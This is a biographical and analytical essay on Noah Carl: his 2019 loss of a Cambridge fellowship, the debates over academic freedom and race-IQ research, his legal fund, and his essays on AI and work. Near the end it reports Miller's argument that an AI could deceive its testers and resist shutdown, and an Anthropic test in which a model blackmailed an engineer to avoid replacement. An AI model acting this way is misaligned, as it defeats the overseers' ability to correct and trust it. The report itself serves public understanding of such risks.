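The Governing Body voted to end the fellowship after receiving the findings, and Bullock announced the outcome on 30 April 2019. He wrote that the findings had made Carl's position "untenable", and he apologised "unreservedly" to the combination room for the hurt and offence. He said that public pressure had not influenced the decision and that Carl had answered the criticisms in two sets of written submissions and in meetings with both Elias and the panel.

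Many of Carl's defenders thought the college had simply given in to the protesters. The protests came first, and without the complaints there would have been no investigation. But in February the college had threatened to discipline some of the protesters, so it was not doing whatever they wanted. It is not clear from the public evidence how much the pressure influenced the fellows who voted.

Tettenborn, a law professor, inferred from the word "untenable" that the college had pressed Carl to resign. Carl described it as a dismissal, as did other reports. More importantly, Tettenborn pointed out that the college's statutes allowed it to remove a fellow only for "grave misconduct" and with the votes of two-thirds of the fellows. He thought collaborating with people who hold lawful views fell far short of that standard. Bullock had told students in December that the investigation was "not disciplinary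 in nature", although disciplinary action could follow. Press accounts of the decision mention neither a finding of grave misconduct nor the size of the vote.

The college published the Master's statement and a version of Elias's report on its website, but not the special investigation panel's report. The public therefore saw only a summary of the panel's conclusions, without the papers it had examined, the criteria it had applied or the names of the alleged extremists. The Independent's headline was about links to far-right extremists, while Varsity's *Brunch Briefing* gave poor scholarship as the main reason for the college's decision. The college's argument that its decision was compatible with academic freedom depended mainly on the poor scholarship.

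### Academic freedom and research standards

The college said it supported controversial research if the work met accepted standards of ethics, integrity and method. In its view, Carl's disputed papers fell below those standards, so academic freedom did not protect them. Some rule of this kind is reasonable because universities judge scholarship whenever they appoint or promote someone, and they couldn't do so if every unfavourable judgement counted as censorship. A student protester told Cherwell that Carl's many publications proved he still had free speech, and that whether such work deserved a fellowship was a separate question.

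Quillette's *Cambridge Capitulates to the Mob and Fires a Young Scholar* (2019) argued that academics should raise faults in research in journals, where the author can reply, and that only specialists can judge specialised work. The argument about specialists goes too far. Colleges regularly ask fellows from other fields to help choose between candidates, and several of the OpenPsych reviewers lacked relevant qualifications. Carl defended the OpenPsych journals in *Noah Carl Controversy*, a Q&A he posted on 7 May 2019. He wrote that he had submitted papers to more than 20 journals and would rank OpenPsych about average for rigour, and that one mainstream journal had accepted a paper of his after a single round with a single reviewer. His example shows that review at mainstream journals can be light too, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a few like-minded people were reviewing one another's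 work.

The argument about journals is better. Weak papers usually get criticised or rejected. Tettenborn noted that Carl had also published in the *British Journal of Sociology*, *Electoral Studies* and other respected journals, and colleges do not normally remove someone for "a few dud articles in a line of very good ones". Daniel Klein, the external examiner of Carl's doctorate, called the dismissal unjust in an article for the John Locke Foundation. He was well placed to judge the thesis, but the critics mostly objected to other papers.

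A breach of research ethics or integrity is much more serious than poor scholarship and could justify dismissal where a weak paper would not. Yet the Master said in the statement that poor scholarship, "among other things", had taken the work outside the protection of academic freedom. If poor scholarship alone were enough, an employer could remove almost any unpopular researcher by finding their weakest papers.

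Ethical objections can also be vague. A leading critic called one of Carl's research subjects, a possible link between cousin marriage and electoral fraud in Britain's Pakistani and Bangladeshi communities, "obviously ethically suspect". The *Times* replied, in an editorial that Quillette quotes, that finding out whether such a link exists is a proper task for a social scientist. The newspaper was right about the choice of subject, although researchers can still study a legitimate subject unethically.

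Carl accepted that some people at the London conference might hold far-right views, but said that he could interact with people who disagreed with him and that nobody there had tried to convert him. He described himself as a moderate conservative. Young asked how the college defined "extremist views" and whether it would apply the same test to fellows on the left. The college's worry about becoming a platform had some basis, since University College London said it had hosted the London conference unknowingly. But the college could have reduced this risk by controlling its own rooms and events, so the risk is a weak reason for ending a fellowship unless there was evidence that Carl planned something similar.

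### Work from before the appointment

Young and Tettenborn both objected that the college had punished Carl for things he did before he arrived. He had not won the fellowship on the strength of the disputed papers, and Young asked why he should now lose it because of them. Tettenborn thought it worrying that a college could elect someone and then change its mind over opinions the person had already expressed.

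The college could reply that it had appointed Carl on part of his record and later seen the rest. Bullock wrote that it had been "completely unaware" of his other activities. If a fellowship rewards the quality of a person's research, bad work still matters even if the author left it out of the application. The panel's finding about the atmosphere in the college may also have concerned Carl's conduct after he arrived, though Tettenborn took it to mean only that he had defended his papers.

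However, the information was easy to find, since press reports had named Carl as a speaker at the conference and criticised his papers two months before the Nomination Committee met. The college was unaware because its procedure excluded such information, and Elias found that Carl had no duty to supply it. It is therefore unfair to say he concealed the papers. These facts don't settle whether the papers were bad enough to justify dismissal once the college had read them.

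### Reasons that outsiders cannot check

Young called the findings "trumped-up charges", partly because the Master's statement did not say which work was at fault or which criteria it had failed to meet. Carl's defenders had made the same complaint about the open letter. The complaint is stronger against the college, because it had spent months investigating and was taking away Carl's job.

Keeping a personnel investigation confidential protects witnesses and also the employee, who may not want every allegation in print. Carl knew enough about the criticisms to answer them in writing and in person, so the secrecy did not deprive him of a hearing. In his May 2019 answers, he said he interpreted events differently from the college but was still taking legal advice and would respond later.

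None of this explains why the college could not name the papers, which were already public. Describing what was wrong with each would not have exposed any witness, and Bullock had promised a transparent investigation. Readers can judge the papers on immigration and terrorism for themselves, but they cannot tell whether the panel condemned those papers or found something worse. Neither the charges nor Young's suspicion that they were invented has therefore been proven.

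### The legal fund and the settlement

Carl began raising money for a legal case against the college in June 2019. In *How Noah Carl is fighting back against Cambridge*, Young quotes him as saying that the case was "about protecting freedom of speech" and not about whether people agreed with his research or politics. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann wrote in UnHerd (2019) that he had donated because academics who challenged orthodoxy on race, sexuality and gender were risking their jobs. By September the fund had passed its $100,000 target, with more than 1,200 donations. Many were anonymous, including one in Bitcoin worth about $11,000.

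In July, Varsity and Cherwell jointly reported on the company behind the fund. According to Texas records, a software developer named Conner Douglass had registered Noah Carl Legal Fund LLC on 12 June. Douglass had also created MakerSupport, a payment platform whose users included the white nationalist Richard Spencer. Cherwell described it as one of the last such sites open to the far right after bans by larger payment companies. Douglass did not respond to Varsity's request for comment.

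Carl replied that he had accepted an offer of web development from Douglass, who had approached him. He said that the developers served people whose fundraising campaigns activists might otherwise shut down, and that he had "no connection to the other individuals" who used them. He added that all the money would go towards his legal costs, and anything left over to a free speech campaign. The reports establish who provided the service, but not that Carl shared the views of its other customers.

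Carl took the case to an employment tribunal, but it ended without a ruling. In *St Edmund's Announcement* (2021), dated 3 March, St Edmund's College stated that it and Carl had settled "without any admission of liability" and that he had withdrawn his claim. It said both had agreed that a long and expensive legal process was in neither side's interest. The terms are confidential.

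## Independent writing since 2019, including on AI

Since losing the fellowship, Carl has written mainly for readers outside universities. He has contributed to the opinion site UnHerd and published a Substack, Noah's Newsletter, which was busiest just before he moved to Aporia. Between 14 May and 3 July 2023 he posted eight essays on the Substack, on subjects that included gun violence, open borders, China's strategy in Ukraine and the war's death toll. He often started from a number or someone else's claim. His essay against open borders opens with Gallup polls from most of the world's countries, and a later post discusses the conservative writer Ed West's remark that Jews are often safer in the eastern half of Europe. The title of another, "Race, IQ and moral worth", recalls his disputed 2018 article. On 19 July he told subscribers that his first article since moving to Aporia had come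 out, and he stopped posting on the Substack in September.

Toby Young, who had defended Carl against Cambridge, started the Daily Sceptic in 2020 under the name Lockdown Sceptics. Carl later became a director of its publisher, Skeptics Ltd. The site's critics accuse it of spreading misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and climate change. Carl wrote against Britain's lockdowns and in support of the Great Barrington Declaration, an October 2020 proposal to let people at low risk live normally while society shielded the old and the ill. Many epidemiologists objected that nobody knew how to shield the vulnerable. They live with younger relatives and depend on carers, who would be catching the virus, and a big enough wave among the healthy could still fill the hospitals. The objection grew stronger when vaccines arrived that December, because people who had avoided infection until then could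 get protection without the risk of infection.

### Aporia and its owners

Carl was introduced as a managing editor of the magazine Aporia on Unsupervised Learning, a podcast by the genetics writer Razib Khan. Carl's co-editor, Bo Winegard, is a social psychologist who taught at Marietta College in Ohio and worked at Quillette before joining Aporia.

In January 2024 the Guardian reported on links between the American activist Christopher Rufo and Aporia, which it called a "scientific racism" journal in its headline. Reports that year named the Human Diversity Foundation, which critics place on the far right, as the magazine's owner and highlighted the magazine's interviews with eugenicists. An editor shares responsibility for what his magazine publishes while he is there, but not for everything its owner does elsewhere.

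When Khan asked the two editors about attacks in the British press, Winegard answered. He said many of the criticisms were muddled, and that journalists had struggled to establish who did what and had confused editors' past associations with present ones. If he is right, some individuals have a fair complaint, but who owned the magazine is a separate question. Khan also raised the impression that Aporia is fixated on race and IQ. Winegard replied that he had said all he had to say on the subject long ago, but kept returning to it because public debate ignored the possibility of cognitive differences between populations. In the episode's summary, the only views attributed to Carl by name are on British politics.

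The copyright line on the magazine's website in 2026 reads "Aporia Magazine", which does not settle who owns it now.

### The reply to Lala and Feldman

Carl returned in November 2024 to the hereditarian hypothesis, which most specialists reject. Kevin Lala and Marcus Feldman, two scientists who study evolution, had just rejected it in "Genes, culture, and scientific racism", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Which environmental factors explain the black–white IQ gap?*, Carl (2024) objected first to the label "racist". He quoted their phrase "racist claims of ubiquitous genetic differences between socially defined races" and their remark that a theory of Ashkenazi Jewish intelligence had "racist underpinnings". He had made the same objection in 2018, and it has some merit, since calling a claim racist does not show that it is false.

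Lala and Feldman also wrote that "there is no scientific evidence" for the view of Arthur Jensen, Charles Murray and other hereditarians that races differ substantially in intelligence for genetic reasons. Carl replied that anyone so dismissive ought to have a compelling alternative, with a large body of evidence showing which environmental factors produce the gaps, and that Lala and Feldman have no such alternative.

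In *Are racial IQ gaps environmental?*, a podcast about the essay, Winegard and Carl discussed possible environmental causes, including racism, stress, poverty, lead poisoning and stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. They also covered the Abecedarian and Milwaukee projects, two American programmes that gave disadvantaged children intensive early education.

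Testing causes one at a time can mislead. Suppose six disadvantages each lower a group's average score by two points. Together they produce a 12-point gap, but a researcher who tests each one alone will find that it explains only a sixth of the gap and may reject all six. Interactions add to the problem, since lead, for example, may do more harm to a badly nourished child.

Carl's demand also applies to his own side. Hereditarians have not identified a set of genes that accounts for the gap, so if failing to name the exact cause counted against an environmental explanation, it would count equally against a genetic one. A gardener with one poorly growing plot can have good reason to suspect the soil before knowing which nutrient it lacks. Carl is right to challenge anyone who claims to know the full environmental explanation. Each well-tested candidate that fails should lower confidence in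 that explanation a little, but this falls far short of positive evidence for genes.

### Whether AI can do the work

Carl's essays on AI deal mostly with what happens to people when machines do their work better than they can. In *Yes, you're going to be replaced*, published on 26 January, Carl (2025) complained of an "immense amount of cope about AI", especially from conservatives. By "cope" he meant attempts to justify positions people should have abandoned. The two he had in mind were that AI is unimpressive and can't do much, and that it can do a lot but its effects on society will be largely or wholly good.

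He listed experiments as evidence against the first. In one, people talked for five minutes with either a human or an AI and then guessed which it was. They judged the best AI to be human 54 per cent of the time, real humans 67 per cent and an obsolete program 22 per cent. In another, researchers secretly submitted AI answers to an online psychology exam at a British university. Markers failed to detect 94 per cent of them, and graded the AI answers half a grade boundary higher than students' answers. In a third, readers with no expertise in poetry couldn't reliably tell AI poems from those of well-known poets, and found the AI poems more beautiful.

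Other studies compared AI with trained people. In one, judges who did not know the study's purpose rated 200 product ideas from MBA students at Wharton, an American business school, and 200 from an AI. The AI produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas. Physicians who compared written answers to 195 medical questions preferred the AI's answer to a doctor's in 79 per cent of cases. In a test of contract review, the best AI matched lawyers for accuracy and was far faster and cheaper.

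These results refute the claim that AI can't do much, which Carl was attacking. They are weaker evidence for the claim in his title. The doctors in the medical study were answering strangers' questions on a public website, and the evaluators rated the text without following any patients. Nobody tried to sell the Wharton products. A job usually combines many tasks, some of which need someone to take responsibility when things go wrong, so an AI can beat a worker at several of them without replacing the worker.

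Carl's case on mathematics has become much stronger since he wrote. He reported that an AI had solved 25 per cent of a set of "frontier math problems" that take human specialists hours or days, a month after the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that they would "resist AIs for several years at least". Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath benchmark, introduced a harder tier in July 2025, and the best model at the time scored about 5 per cent on it. Later models far surpassed that score within about two years of Tao's prediction.

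Evidence about employment is more mixed. Kässi (2025), in *Future of work, employment and careers*, used records from an online labour platform to study demand for different kinds of work after the launch of ChatGPT. The total number of job postings did not change, and demand fell only for the minority of jobs that AI could directly replace. This counts against a general collapse in work during the first years of chatbots, but the fall in demand for replaceable jobs fits Carl's reasoning. The important question is how large that minority becomes as AI improves, which can't be answered with data from the early years, and models can now take on much more.

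Carl and Winegard continued the argument in *Yes, you're going to be replaced*, an Aporia podcast released on 23 February 2025. They compared AI with earlier technologies and discussed chatbots' growing place in human relationships and how hard it is to make a living from chess. They also criticised the speech that the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had just given at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vance had said that AI would make people more productive and would never replace them.

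### Whether people need the work

Carl had argued against the second position, that the effects will be good, seven weeks earlier. In *Is progress always good?*, Carl and Winegard (2024) responded to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had said on a podcast that people can find plenty of purpose in improving human well-being. Carl and Winegard thought that talk of the West already suffering from a crisis of meaning was overblown, but that AI might cause one.

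They based this on a theory from evolutionary psychology. According to the theory, early humans survived in small bands that depended on cooperation, so people evolved to find meaning in being valuable to their group, or having what psychologists call "coalitional value". Meeting challenges and solving problems makes people feel useful in a way that consuming things does not. If AI became better than humans at most or all creative intellectual work, including music, journalism, science and law, people would have plenty to consume but very little to contribute "beyond inputting prompts".

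Carl and Winegard argued that machines should take over drudgery, but that AI threatens the work people enjoy most. They were answering the common view that displaced workers find something else to do, as happened when the share of people working in agriculture fell from about 80 per cent before the industrial revolution to a few per cent now. In their view, a musician who becomes a "prompt engineer" has a new job but a less meaningful one. They also imagined a scientist who solves a problem after many years, and asked whether he would have been better off with the answer on the first day.

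Carl and Winegard cited evidence that unemployment and feeling like a burden in old age are among the strongest predictors of depression. They also cited experiments in which people thought less of themselves when others chose to exclude them from a group task than when they were excluded by lottery. They think money may not compensate for lost usefulness, because it raises life satisfaction partly or largely by raising a person's rank. As evidence, they noted that individuals become more satisfied when they get richer, yet average happiness in the United States is no higher than in the early 1970s. In Finland, living standards almost doubled over about four decades while life satisfaction stayed the same.

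The unemployment evidence supports the authors' argument less than it seems to. Someone who loses a job today falls behind neighbours who still have theirs. If AI took over most people's work at once, that loss of rank would largely disappear, and the authors' own account of money suggests that rank matters a lot. They do say that coalitional value is not wholly relative, since everyone in a successful band of foragers can feel more useful than everyone in a failing one. But studies of unemployed people in a working society can't separate the effect of losing rank from the effect of feeling less useful. The happiness figures suggest that further growth may not make rich countries happier, but these countries also automated a great deal of work over the same decades without becoming much less happy.

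Another difficulty with Carl and Winegard's argument is that people can be outperformed without becoming useless. People value their relatives and friends for reasons other than being the best at something. A child still needs a parent who cooks worse than a restaurant. The argument is more convincing for people whose sense of purpose depends on original discovery or professional skill, and Carl and Winegard admit that people who are content to consume might do well.

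In *Steven Pinker replies to our article on progress and meaning*, Pinker accused them of inventing views for him. He wrote that he had never promised a world without hardship, and that his books explain why such a world is impossible. He compared worrying about what to do there to worrying about "what harp music to bring to heaven". He added that every successful scientific theory raises deeper questions. New technologies have costs, he argued, but should be judged by whether their benefits are larger, and a world with many fat people is better than one with widespread famine. On boredom, he replied that "Trouble will find us" and that people will find meaning in reducing the suffering it causes.

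Carl and Winegard replied, in comments published with Pinker's, that the two sides were talking past each other. They were right on the main point. Pinker showed that problems will not run out, but they worried that machines would solve the problems that remain. If disease persists and an AI finds the cures, a medical researcher could still lose the work that gave her life purpose. Pinker's answer holds up better for work where the human presence is part of the help, such as comforting someone who is dying. He was also right that the harms should be weighed against the benefits. Carl and Winegard's thought experiment about the lone scientist leaves out the patients, and the benefit to them of a cure that arrives ten years early may outweigh the disappointment of a great many scientists.

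Carl later discussed the same question with Pinker in an Aporia podcast, *Steven Pinker: Will AI strip our lives of meaning?* In another episode, *Is progress always good?*, he and Winegard talked about their essay, the future of human value under AI, and the Amish, who restrict the technologies they adopt.

### Catastrophic risk

Carl has written little about the possibility that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. He and Winegard said in their 2024 essay that they did not have in mind "some far-fetched scenario" in which superintelligent robots enslave people or turn them into paperclips. The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal so single-mindedly that it uses up everything else. Carl and Winegard didn't explain why they called such scenarios far-fetched, and their argument about meaning doesn't depend on that claim.

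James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, takes a much more worried view in an article published by Aporia. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, he argues that an AI much smarter than people would probably drive humanity to extinction unless its makers first learned to give it human values. The second half of the title refers to his hope that AI will improve medicine soon enough to help him after a stroke.

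Miller argues that because developers train an AI on huge amounts of data instead of programming its values line by line, they can't reliably predict what it will end up wanting. Testing may not reveal this either, since an AI clever enough to know what its examiners want to hear could pass their tests whatever its real aims. Miller compares developers to King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to his daughters' declarations of love and trusted the two who were lying. Miller adds that almost any aim gives an AI a reason to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources, including those that people need to survive.

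As evidence he cites a test in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model often tried to blackmail him. The researchers designed the scenario to pressure the model, so the result doesn't measure how often AI would behave this way in ordinary use. But it does show that a model can act to prevent its own replacement without being told to, a step in Miller's argument that a reader might have dismissed as science fiction.

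Miller and Carl agree more closely about work. Miller asks whether it is realistic to expect humans to be employable in five or ten years, and whether parents should still push teenagers through subjects they dislike for the sake of a career.
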